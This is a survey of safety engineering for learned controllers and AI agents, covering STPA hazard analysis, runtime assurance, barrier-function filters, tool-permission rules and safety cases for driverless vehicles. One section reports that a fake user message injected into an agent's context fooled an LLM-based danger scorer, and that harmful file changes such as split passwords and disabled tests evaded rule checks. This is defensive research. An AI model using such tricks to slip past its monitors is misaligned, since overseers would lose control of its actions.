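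The team did the analysis in three sessions: four days on training and the aircraft alone, then five days on further training and the aircraft with its agent, then two days on the agent's part in more detail. The sessions followed the usual airworthiness and safety assessments, according to the abstract in MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*.

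### What the team found

The command limiters checked each command separately, so an agent could, for example, overstress the aircraft by combining a hard pull-up with a fast roll, each within its own limit. They also did not account for earlier commands, so they would not stop an agent from rocking the aircraft in ever larger swings. Bowers and Thomas recommended a mechanism to prevent unsafe manoeuvres, and according to the abstract, the team created new mitigations for the unsafe combinations.

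The aircraft's mechanism for automatically disabling the agent used altitude and speed limits that were hard to change. Testers usually want to try a false limit first, such as a floor of 10,000 feet, so that they can descend through it and check that the agent switches off while there is still plenty of room to recover. With fixed limits, they could only test the mechanism by flying to the real ones. They also couldn't easily narrow the limits to the speeds and altitudes approved for the test, so they needed a new mechanism to enforce that range. Bowers and Thomas recommended making such limits adjustable and involving testers earlier in the design.

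The remote pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing. The display showed whether the aircraft was in autonomy mode, but the agent was not always in control in that mode. A pilot who thinks the agent is flying when it isn't may leave the aircraft with nobody in control. The abstract describes such confusion as potentially catastrophic. Bowers and Thomas recommended showing the pilot the agent's status unambiguously. The automatic handover manoeuvre also introduced risks that nobody had foreseen.

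The team could find all of these flaws without examining the network's weights, and most of them would matter just as much with a conventional autopilot. The findings are good evidence that STPA can reveal problems that remain after a normal review. They do not show how much STPA itself contributed, because the team also spent up to eleven extra days looking, and another method might have found some of the same flaws in that time.

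### Control by procedure

Procedural control means that people enforce a constraint that the machine does not. Before the XQ-58A flight, the team agreed on abort limits and discussed how the agent might misbehave. During the flight, the remote pilot had to notice if the aircraft exceeded a limit and then disable the agent by hand. The team could deal with gaps in the aircraft's own safeguards by adding or changing such procedures, but Bowers and Thomas found that this "tends to be heavy handed".

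Suppose the swings of the rocking motion double in size every second and become dangerous at 40 degrees of bank. A pilot who needs three seconds to notice and react would have to abort at 5 degrees, which would rule out most ordinary turns. This procedure would prevent the team from testing much of what it wanted to, and it would still depend on the pilot reacting in time. A mechanism that detected growing swings could leave the agent free to bank steeply. The Department of Defense also places procedures and training last in its order of preference for safeguards.

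Test teams often have little choice of remedy, because the design is fixed by the time they see it. McCafferty and Bumgardner, in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, had this problem with a remotely piloted scale model of an Airbus A320, which had no learned agent. They could influence the displays, but most of their remedies were procedural. One indicator showed that the automatic guidance system was healthy but not whether it was in control, a flaw much like the one on the XQ-58A. Their procedure required the operator to expect, when switching modes, that the system would not take over.

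Bowers and Thomas conclude that engineers should use STPA during design. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) uses STPA this way for a hypothetical flight test, in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation with a crewed one. A safety pilot would be on board, and separate software would prevent collisions.

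Working this early let them use the analysis to shape the agent's training. For example, crossing the leader's jet wash quickly may be harmless, but staying in it can cause a loss of control. They therefore made avoiding the jet wash a "soft" constraint, which the agent would learn to respect but nothing would strictly enforce. They also relied on procedures, such as flying only by day and in good visibility, keeping other traffic away and trying every scenario in simulation first.

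### Whether STPA finds more than other methods

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes of accidents that older methods found, along with many more, and took much less time and money.

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), sponsored by the FAA, provides the best support from regulators for the method. About 20 experts from the FAA, EASA, NASA, Brazil's aviation regulator and the International Civil Aviation Organization learned STPA and tried it on real systems that had already been through standard assessments, without knowing which problems had later appeared in service. They found real flaws that the original teams had missed and recommended adding STPA to safety assessments.

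Most of the experts also believed that STPA would have caught the 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current methods. This is weaker evidence, because they already knew how the aircraft's accidents had happened. The evaluation's findings come mainly from surveys of people who had just been taught the method. Thomas also co-wrote both the evaluation report and the handbook.

Other comparisons are less favourable to STPA. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to the same forward collision avoidance system and got similar results (*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*). Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues tried four methods with people from the mining industry and concluded that none was effective alone (*Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*). They found STPA narrow in scope but useful for finding gaps in the design of a control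 system. However, they spent only 75 minutes on STPA in each workshop, including the introduction, whereas Bowers and Thomas recommend at least five days for a detailed analysis.

STPA therefore does not seem to replace failure analysis entirely. McCafferty and Bumgardner had trouble using it to identify specific hardware and software failures, and they could not use it to determine whether their aircraft had the right batteries. An engineer who wants to know what happens when a sensor breaks still has good reason to use FMEA.

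### How much depends on the analysts

Another objection is that the results depend on who does the analysis. In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) tested STPA and two other methods for analysing whole systems. They measured how consistent people were when they repeated an analysis and how well their results matched a reference. STPA identified the most risks, but its reliability and validity were weak to moderate. The other two methods did no better, and differences between the three were not statistically significant.

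An analysis can be incomplete even if the four forms of unsafe control action are provably complete, as Leveson and Thomas say they are. An analyst using the table asks when braking would be dangerous, but still has to think of the wet runway. The black-box assumption removes the need to guess which commands a learned agent will tend to issue, but people still have to imagine the situations in which each command would do harm.

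A good team reduces this problem but needs expertise and time. Thomas and Van Houdt advise including an experienced facilitator, who typically needs years of practice on large projects. McCafferty and Bumgardner estimate that they needed 10 to 15 hours of reading and tutorials to become comfortable with STPA. Their analysis covered 33 control actions, identified 73 unsafe control actions, and took significantly longer than an ordinary test hazard analysis would have.

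This seems to contradict the handbook's claim that STPA takes less work, but the handbook may be comparing it with a different method. STPA could well take less work than a full set of fault trees for an airliner and more than the worksheet a flight test team normally fills in. Eleven days is a short time to spend on an experimental jet, but a company that changes its software agent every week could not repeat such an analysis each time.

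### Doing without probabilities

STPA does not estimate how likely an accident is. Its advocates leave this out on purpose because they do not think software and people fail at random the way worn parts do. Leveson and Thomas cite a manufacturer that predicted one case of cell venting in its aircraft batteries every 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

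Leaving out probabilities can also improve the search for hazards. McCafferty and Bumgardner found that it stopped people from dismissing an error with "the operator would never do that". People instead had to ask what might lead the operator to make the error, and many actions that seemed foolish looked reasonable once they imagined a misleading display.

This is a good argument for leaving probabilities out while looking for hazards, but somebody must later decide which hazards to fix first and whether to accept the remaining risk. STPA can rank hazards by the losses they could cause, but that does not help to choose between two hazards that could each kill someone. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* prioritised radiotherapy scenarios by how much they interested the local hospital department, and acknowledged that this was subjective and that other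 departments could not rely on the results.

Hassall and colleagues suggest a hybrid in which analysts use STPA to find the failures and then rate the likelihood and impact of each. That would fit the military's risk table, which requires both ratings. The ratings would still be guesses for a learned agent that has barely flown, but they would be explicit, and the team could revise them as flight data came in.

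### When the agent can stay a black box

The XQ-58A team could plan for any command because it had a controlled test range and enough height to recover from a mistake. A driverless taxi has no such margin, since one sharp turn could hit a cyclist within a second. Analysts who assumed the taxi might do anything at any time would have to conclude it should not drive. To approve it, they need evidence of how its policy behaves, from learning assurance, testing or experience on the road. They can use STPA to identify which behaviour matters most, but not to estimate how often it will occur.

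How much the analysis of a software agent has to cover depends on what the operator lets the agent do. If the agent can only draft payments, and a person checks each one before the bank receives it, analysts can assume that any draft might be wrong and concentrate on the check. If the agent can run any command on a company's servers, the safeguards have to handle every possible command. Researchers are extending System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to cover training data and the training process, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies it to the most advanced general-purpose models. For agents with broad powers, the simplest way to make the analysis manageable may be to remove some of those powers.

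## Enclosing the agent in limits that are verified separately

Some control engineers would restrict an agent only when its actions would be dangerous. They leave the learned policy unverified and place a small, simple program between it and the machine. The program passes on the policy's commands while they are safe and replaces them when they are not. The main attraction of this approach, called runtime assurance, is that engineers have to verify only the small program. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that this verification gets no harder as the policy grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when the policy changes. They still want some confidence in the policy itself.

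One such system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects human pilots. In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its response did not depend on why the pilot had stopped flying, so the same arrangement can work when a neural network is flying.

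### The Simplex pattern

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the usual design, the Simplex architecture, to work by Seto and colleagues in 1998. Sha later summed it up as "using simplicity to control complexity". A learned controller does the job, and a backup controller can do little except keep the system safe. A monitor checks whether the next command would take the system somewhere the backup could not rescue it from, and a switch decides which controller's command goes through. For the uncrewed aircraft, the taxi and the software agent, the parts might look like this:

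| Part | Uncrewed aircraft | Driverless taxi | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | Policy that sets thrust and steering | Models that choose manoeuvres | Language model that proposes tool calls |
| Monitor | Checks height, speed, traffic and airspace limits | Checks position, visibility and distance to others | Checks the tool and its arguments against rules |
| Backup | Levels off or climbs | Brakes or pulls over | Refuses the call or asks a person |
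| Where the backup ends | A holding circle | A stop out of traffic | A paused task |

The backup can be far less capable than the learned policy. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The policy proposes actions, but the system carries them out only while they pass the monitor's checks. Designers also have to decide when to return control to the policy. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. If control returns the moment the danger passes, the system may switch back and forth between the two controllers, which wears out machinery and jolts passengers.

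### The safe set

A system can satisfy every safety constraint now and still be certain to violate one soon. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that currently satisfies the constraints, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which a controller can keep satisfying them indefinitely. Runtime assurance has to keep the system inside the safe set.

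Suppose the uncrewed aircraft is descending at 50 m/s towards a floor that it must not cross. The monitor and controls take half a second to react, and the backup can then slow the descent at 20 m/s². The aircraft drops 25 metres before anything happens and another 62.5 metres while it levels off:

d = vT + v²/(2a) = 50 × 0.5 + 50²/(2 × 20) = 87.5 m

Here v is the speed of descent, T is the delay and a is the recovery acceleration. The backup must take over at least 87.5 metres above the floor. At this speed, every extra tenth of a second of delay raises the limit by 5 metres, so a full second would raise it to 112.5 metres. If the designers assumed half a second but the real delay was a full second, the aircraft would cross the floor still descending at about 32 m/s. Doubling the speed to 100 m/s has a larger effect than doubling the delay, raising the limit to 300 metres.

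A Simplex switch would leave the policy alone down to 87.5 metres and then apply the full recovery. Engineers who want a gentler intervention use a filter, which changes the policy's command as little as possible. Many times a second, it solves this problem:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to ∇h(x)·[f(x) + g(x)u] + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The inequality is the barrier condition. Its symbols have the following meanings:

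- x is the state of the system, here the aircraft's height and speed of descent.
- u_des is the command that the policy asked for, and u is the command that the filter sends. The filter makes the squared distance between them as small as it can.
- h(x) is the safety margin, which is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside.
- f(x) is how the state changes without any command, and g(x)u is the change that the command adds.
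- ∇h(x) is how sensitive the margin is to each part of the state, so the whole first term is the rate at which the margin is growing or shrinking.
- α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. It sets how fast the margin may shrink.

The margin can therefore shrink quickly while it is large, more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all once it reaches zero. For the descending aircraft, the designers could reserve a fixed 25 metres for the delay and use h = z − 25 − v²/40, where z is the height above the floor and v is the descent speed. If they let the margin shrink by at most its own size per second, the filter must require an upward acceleration of at least 20(1 − h/v). A policy that commands a steady descent at 50 m/s can then continue unchanged above 137.5 metres. If the aircraft is still descending at that speed at 112.5 metres, the filter requires 10 m/s², and at 87.5 metres it requires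 the full 20 m/s².

These guarantees hold only for the engineers' model of the aircraft. If ice or a heavy load cut the recovery acceleration to 15 m/s², the aircraft would need about 108 metres, and a backup that started at 87.5 metres would be too late. Designers can allow for such errors by requiring the barrier condition to hold for every disturbance within a stated range, but this makes the safe set smaller and leaves the policy fewer states to operate in.

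For simple systems, engineers can calculate the safe set in advance. Where this is too hard, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state and intervene when the simulated path comes too close to a limit. Auto GCAS works this way. The simulation must end in a state where the system can safely remain, and it becomes less reliable the further ahead it runs.

### Limits that conflict or come too early

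A safe set covers only the dangers its designers specified. The XQ-58A's limiters checked each command separately and so missed dangerous combinations. A safe set defined over the whole state could exclude those combinations, but only if its designers included structural loads. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a related gap in driving, where most filters check for collisions and whether the next manoeuvre is feasible. A car can avoid every collision and still end up unable to complete its trip without entering a restricted area.

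Limits can also conflict. If an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace, one experimental system avoids the ground first and may cross the airspace boundary in the process. A single program that considers both limits could look for a manoeuvre that respects both, but Hobbs, Mote and colleagues warn that integrating the limits this way takes much more time and money.

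Intervening too early is also a problem, because pilots may switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up by Auto GCAS would probably be enough. The system's developers ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, then "do not interfere", then "prevent collisions". In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the developers decided that a recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. For the aircraft descending at 50 m/s, that allows the recovery to start up to 75 metres above the 87.5-metre limit.

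A neural network will not switch off its monitor out of annoyance, but its operator might if the monitor keeps interrupting deliveries.

### What ASTM F3269 adds

The standards body ASTM turned the pattern into a standard for uncrewed aircraft, F3269, in 2017. The 2021 revision, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, presents runtime assurance as an alternative or a supplement to evidence from the design process. The untrusted part can be a neural network, a commercial autopilot whose source code the aircraft's designers cannot see, or a person. A person can also be the backup.

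The standard distinguishes predefined bounds, which the aircraft must never cross, from the trigger threshold, where the monitor acts. In the example, the floor is a predefined bound and the trigger threshold is 87.5 metres above it. The threshold can change with the aircraft's speed. If the aircraft crosses a predefined bound, the runtime assurance system has failed, even if the learned policy gave the bad command.

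Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped to revise the standard, explain that the monitor, switch and backup need the assurance level that the function they protect would otherwise have needed. If a mistake by the policy could be catastrophic, all three must meet Level A. Runtime assurance therefore shifts the burden of proof from the policy to these components, which is worthwhile because engineers know how to develop a short conventional program to Level A, whereas EASA will not at first accept a learned component at that level. ASTM also expects that designers will be able to upgrade the untrusted function after certification with fewer changes to the approval.

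The standard adds an "input manager", which checks data from untrusted sources before the monitor uses it. Some data is much easier to check than other data. The aircraft can compare its altimeter with satellite positioning, but the taxi's monitor needs the positions of pedestrians. If it gets these from the same trained detector as the policy, both will miss any pedestrian the detector misses. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the pattern from control to perception to address this. It builds on the idea that different algorithms or types of sensor are less likely to fail together than copies of the same one.

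### Making an operational design domain enforceable

An operational design domain constrains a system only if something checks that the system stays within it. To enforce one, designers have to state each condition as something the system can measure, give the system a way to detect when it is about to leave the domain, and specify what it does then.

Nagarajan and colleagues limit the aircraft's operating domain to points where a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a backup can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing at a point where the designers want the aircraft to operate, they must build it or forbid operation there. The limits can cover altitude, speed, area and the length of the flight. The domain therefore depends on what the safeguards can handle, and not only on where the developers collected training data.

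*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents built on language models. Its example is a care-home robot that must visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring them water if needed. Before the robot moves, one layer of software checks its plan against the caregiver's request and the home's rules. A second layer compares sensor data with the approved domain, which includes lighting, obstacles and who may enter a room. It blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way and allows a dim corridor only at reduced speed. A third layer controls the robot's motion.

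The position paper argues that no single check can do all three jobs, because the information each one needs becomes available at a different time. The guarantees can be combined, so if each layer works in 99% of runs, all three work in at least 97%. However, the paper only describes a design and leaves open how to estimate those percentages from an agent's runs. It also distinguishes checking the domain from detecting unfamiliar inputs, since a street can look just like the training images and still be outside the area where the taxi may drive.

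When a system can't continue safely, it enters its minimal risk condition. A taxi can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't, so an aircraft's designers might choose a holding circle. Reaching the condition takes time, so the monitor has to act before the system leaves its domain, just as the aircraft has to pull up before it reaches the floor. Suppose the taxi needs 20 seconds to find a place to pull over, and fog can go from acceptable to blinding in 10 seconds. The designers would have to make the taxi pull over while the fog is still acceptable, or ensure that it can stop safely in thicker fog. They also have to consider where it stops, since a taxi stopped on a railway crossing is not in a minimal risk condition.

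### Shielding during training

In reinforcement learning, an agent penalized for collisions may still take a risky shortcut if it earns more reward overall, as in the earlier delivery example. Shielding puts a runtime assurance filter between the agent and its environment, which blocks forbidden actions regardless of their reward. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues note that safety is hard to weight correctly in a reward, and that a reward does not guarantee safe behavior once the agent is in use. A filter can protect a physical robot while it explores during training and remain in place afterward.

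Researchers have not settled how best to combine a shield with learning. A policy that has always trained behind one may never learn to avoid danger by itself, which matters if the shield later fails. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues therefore planned to compare networks trained with and without a filter in their proposed formation flight. Shielding also requires a model of how actions affect safety, and Bensalem and colleagues think the environments of language-model agents do not provide one.

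### Hazards of the safeguards themselves

The monitor and backup can also go wrong. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues looked for such problems in what they describe as the first use of STPA on a neural network enclosed by runtime assurance. They analyzed a hypothetical formation flight, Have Leash, that would use either the X-62 VISTA (a modified F-16) or a Learjet.

The test aircraft would have three layers of protection. A filter would prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside the test range. A separate envelope monitor would hand control to the safety pilot if quantities such as speed, roll or structural load went outside set limits. The pilot could also take over at any time. The analysis began with five kinds of accident and six hazards, then examined each signal between the parts. These are some of the ways in which the filter itself could be unsafe:

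| Unsafe behaviour | How it could happen | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sends an unsafe command | It receives a wrong position for one of the aircraft | Check each input against recent values and the aircraft's limits, and alert the pilot |
| Sends an unsafe command | It steers into the lead aircraft's jet wash, which it does not model | The pilot watches for this |
| Sends no correction | A crew member switches it back on when the aircraft are already too close | Warn the crew before they switch it on |
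| Sends a correction too late | Its calculation overruns the time available | Require it to finish within part of that time |

Several of these follow from the mathematics of safe sets. A filter can keep an aircraft inside the safe set only if the aircraft starts there, so the analysts added a check on its position before each test. The crew might need to move the test range's boundary in flight. The analysts would allow this only while the pilot was flying, with an immediate alert if the aircraft could not stay within the new boundary. They also added signals to show the crew whether the filter was active, intervening or faulty.

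The analysis also shows that the two automatic safeguards, the filter and the envelope monitor, rely on the same aircraft sensors and position reports as the network, so one bad report could mislead all three. The pilot can check independently by looking out of the window. An uncrewed aircraft would need another independent source of information.

Have Leash was a plan for an experiment, and it describes its detailed requirements as early research. It does not yet specify how often the filter could acceptably miss a danger or intervene unnecessarily. The analysis is good evidence that a simple safeguard needs its own hazard analysis, but it provides no evidence of how well the filter would perform.

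### Permission rules for software agents

*GURU* (2026) applies the Simplex pattern to a hierarchy of learned agents doing engineering work. The agents propose actions, a rules engine checks them, and validated conventional software takes over when necessary. Most proposals for software agents are simpler. They check each tool call, which is a request to run a tool with specific arguments, and allow it, deny it or send it to a person for review.

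*Agentao* (2026) uses these three outcomes and applies its absolute prohibitions first, so that a broad permission cannot override a prohibition. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) scans the code an agent has written and pauses before running a sensitive tool, such as one that writes to a database. *PolicyGuide* (2026) blocks tools that change data until other tools have confirmed the facts the operator's policy requires. For example, a refund tool might stay blocked until the order records show the customer returned the goods. *ToolFence* (2026) works out the agent's permissions from the user's request before the agent reads anything from outside, so instructions hidden in a web page cannot add to those permissions.

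In the last two, conventional code enforces the block, but a language model helps decide what the agent may do. This departs from the Simplex pattern, in which engineers verify the monitor. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) cites an experiment that shows the risk. A language model scored an agent's tool calls for danger, and a person reviewed any call that scored at least 3 out of 10. When the researchers inserted a fake message from the user, the average score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7. In 12 of 30 runs, the score fell below the threshold for review.

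Zabolotnii proposes that a learned component should never be able to authorise an important action. An action must pass every mandatory check, and an unknown result counts as a failure. A human approval lapses if the action or the relevant rules change before the agent acts. Some systems instead add up weighted warning signs and block an action when the total is high enough. In one published example, the weights were 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and the threshold was 0.6, so no single warning sign, however serious, could block an action.

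He tested the rules on a coding agent's file changes, of which 87 were harmful or needed review and 87 were harmless. The weighted score with its example weights let through 80 of the 87 bad changes. The strict checks let through 7, and none after he improved them on the same cases. They also refused 2 harmless changes. He then had a model from another company write new cases without seeing the checks, and 35 of the 79 bad changes got through. Some were placeholder passwords or other cases that the checks were not meant to catch. Without those, 16 of 62 still got through, including passwords split across several lines and new ways of disabling software tests. A weighted score with better settings made the same mistakes, because no way of combining warning signs can catch a change that shows none of them.

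*ToolGuardian* (2026) also tested its rules on labelled cases and similarly concludes that deterministic rules can still be wrong or incomplete. Bensalem and colleagues report that another system, AgentSpec, prevented unsafe actions in over 90% of cases with coding agents. All these tests used prepared cases, so they cannot show how often the rules would fail in ordinary use.

Other proposals have less supporting evidence. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define an "operational envelope" for business agents. For example, a compliance agent is allowed to flag suspicious payments but not to approve loans, and must never tell customers that it has reported them. In their tests, scenarios generated with the help of formal descriptions of an industry covered 48% of the relevant regulations, compared with 33% for scenarios based on invented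 users. They did not test whether anything could keep an agent inside its envelope during use. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, have written software that restricts an agent as its behaviour drifts, but have not yet measured how well it works.

### Files, messages and money

A spending cap gives a software agent a true safe set. If the cap is $500 and the agent has spent $380, the margin is $120, and the monitor refuses any larger payment. Refusing never reduces the margin, so it is always a safe backup. If every payment goes through the monitor, it can guarantee that the agent will not spend more than $500, but not that the agent will pay the right people.

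Operators usually want to prevent harms that are harder to count. Marín and Chaudhary describe an agent that sends $4,800 to the same account five times in a row. The agent's permissions allow each transfer, but together the transfers may be structuring, the crime of splitting a payment to avoid a reporting rule. A monitor that keeps a record of past transfers could catch this pattern, but five honest payments to a supplier could look the same, and the information needed to tell them apart may be in a contract that the monitor doesn't have.

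Messages are harder still, because the same spreadsheet may be harmless to send to the company's accountant and disastrous to send to a competitor. A monitor can use an aircraft's distance to the ground to judge how close it is to a crash, but there is no measurement of how close an email is to a breach of confidence. A backup can restore a deleted file, but it cannot undo a leak once the agent has sent the email.

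Refusal can also cause harm. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave both copies unusable, and one that puts off a medical order may delay treatment. In such cases, doing nothing is not a minimal risk condition, and the designers have to find one.

Operators can make more of the agent's actions recoverable. They can copy files before the agent edits them, hold its payments for a day and keep its messages as drafts until someone has read them. These measures give the monitor a working backup, but they slow the agent and take more of people's time.

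## Approving the agent on a safety case and its record in service

An operator can hold a software agent's payments for a day, but a driverless taxi has to act within a second and cannot undo a collision. A good monitor and backup still leave some risk of a crash, and someone has to decide whether that risk is low enough for the taxi to carry passengers. Many engineers and regulators who work on driverless vehicles doubt that any fixed test can settle this. They want the maker to argue that its vehicle is safe, let auditors examine how the company manages safety, and keep reporting what happens after release.

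Fixed tests work for specific requirements. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) gives the example of a minimum following distance, which testers can mark pass or fail in each of many scenarios. The most important requirements are more general. For example, the draft UN rules on automated driving require that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*. Nobody can list every situation in which a taxi might cause a collision, and a developer who knows the test scenarios can train the policy to pass them. For general requirements, the maker therefore has to supply a convincing argument with quantified evidence.

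The car industry defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) points out that makers have to justify a claim of safety before and after release, and that courts may re-examine their reasoning if someone sues.

### How a safety case is built

A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as that the taxi is acceptably safe on certain streets. Its writers break the claim into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence, such as a test result or a hazard analysis. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses two kinds of argument to connect claims. In decomposition, several narrow claims together establish a broader one. In substitution, a claim about one thing, such as behaviour in a simulator, stands in for a claim about another, such as behaviour on the road. The writers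 also record warrants, which are the conditions a step depends on, and defeaters, which are findings that could undo a claim. A warrant for the simulator might be that its brakes behave like real ones, and a track test showing that they don't would be a defeater.

The worked example in that paper is a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The company's managers have to decide whether to fund more work, so the case argues that a full safety case would be possible once the planned controls exist and the evidence meets its objectives, not that the agent is safe to deploy. Developers can therefore use a safety case to plan their work as well as to justify a release.

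Suppose a taxi operator wants to argue that it can operate safely in Austin, Texas. The fragment below uses results for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. The results come from *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by IIHS, an insurer-funded research institute. Smart Cities Dive reported the per-mile rates. The claim and the acceptance criterion are invented for illustration.

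| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In Austin, the taxi has fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers do. |
| Acceptance criterion | The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the taxi's crash rate is below the human rate. |
| Argument | The taxi drives in Austin as it does elsewhere, so its record across four cities applies. |
| Warrant | Austin's roads and traffic do not differ in ways that matter to the taxi. |
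| Evidence | The taxis had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million, against 4.06 for human drivers. |
| Counter-evidence | In Austin itself, the taxis' rate was 4% higher than the human rate. |

The record across four cities easily meets the criterion, because 64 crashes give an interval of about 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles. The counter-evidence casts doubt on the warrant, since Austin might be different. But the Austin figure covers only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. Human drivers at the four-city average would have had about two crashes in that distance. One crash more or less would change the result by about half, so the Austin record is too small to refute the claim or to meet the criterion by itself. A good safety case would report this, and the operator might keep its Austin fleet small until it had more data.

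By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin. Its published rates imply about 11 injury crashes there, compared with about 68 for human drivers over the same distance. Injury crashes are not the same as police-reportable crashes, but these figures largely rebut the counter-evidence. Waymo could only get these data by driving in Austin, so the case for starting there had to rely on evidence from elsewhere.

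### The UN regulation of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) identifies it as UN Regulation No. 185. A companion Global Technical Regulation takes the same approach for the members of a separate agreement, including the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles instead of seeking approval before sale.

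The two texts have four main parts:

- **Safety management system.** The maker needs a system for managing safety from development through production to use on the road. Sidley's account of the draft technical regulation mentions periodic audits by people inside and outside the company.
- **Testing.** The maker tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads. Simulation can cover many scenarios cheaply but may misrepresent the world, while a track allows staged emergencies with a real vehicle. Road tests expose the vehicle to situations that nobody scripted. The maker has to show that its simulations are credible, and authorities may ask for demonstrations or more tests.
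- **Safety case.** The maker uses the results to argue that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk within its ODD.
- **In-service monitoring.** After release, the maker investigates safety-relevant events, reports them to the authorities and updates its hazard analysis. A recorder on the vehicle stores the data.

If a taxi clipped a cyclist while pulling over, for instance, the maker would retrieve the recording and report the event. It might then find that its hazard analysis had considered cyclists only at junctions. It would have to add the hazard, test for it and revise the part of the safety case that depended on the original analysis.

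The regulation requires a level of safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver, but the draft Sidley describes gives no number for that level. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Some basic definitions were still under discussion in May. One group proposed counting animals as road users, and some experts asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects.

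UN News expected the regulation to enter into force in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*), but the British government expected this to happen in early 2027 (Department for Transport, *Automated vehicles*, 2026).

### American and British approaches

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, covers what the safety case for an autonomous vehicle should include. It has no driving test to pass and no maximum crash rate. It lists many topics that the developer must address or give reasons for leaving out, and it requires an independent assessment of the case. The approaches differ mainly in who checks the case and how safe the vehicle has to be:

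| | Status | Required level of safety | Who checks the safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Adopted June 2026 | Competent and careful human driver | The authority that approves the vehicle |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | The developer defines and defends it | An independent assessor |
| SELF DRIVE Act, as introduced | Bill in Congress | No unreasonable risk | The federal regulator, if it asks |
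| British draft principles | Draft for consultation | Careful and competent human driver | The UN approval process, before a separate decision by the transport secretary |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would forbid makers to sell a driverless vehicle without first developing a safety case for it. The case would have to describe the vehicle's ODD, the hazard analyses, the maker's own acceptance criteria and how the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition. Makers would have to report serious crashes to a national database and report their mileage every quarter for five years. States could not ban the sale of a vehicle that has a safety case.

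The bill has moved slowly, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 7390 (119th) Passage Likelihood* lists it at the committee stage. A House subcommittee forwarded it by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, according to Congress Docket. Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had co-written the draft, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, offered a replacement text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), so the details may change. A separate proposal would cover driverless trucks, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

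Britain's draft Statement of Safety Principles would guide the transport secretary in deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself on public roads. Its ten principles describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, interacting safely with emergency services and operating only within the vehicle's limits. The Department for Transport considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials will be too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, local crash records are not always reliable, and collision data arrive only after the decision to authorise.

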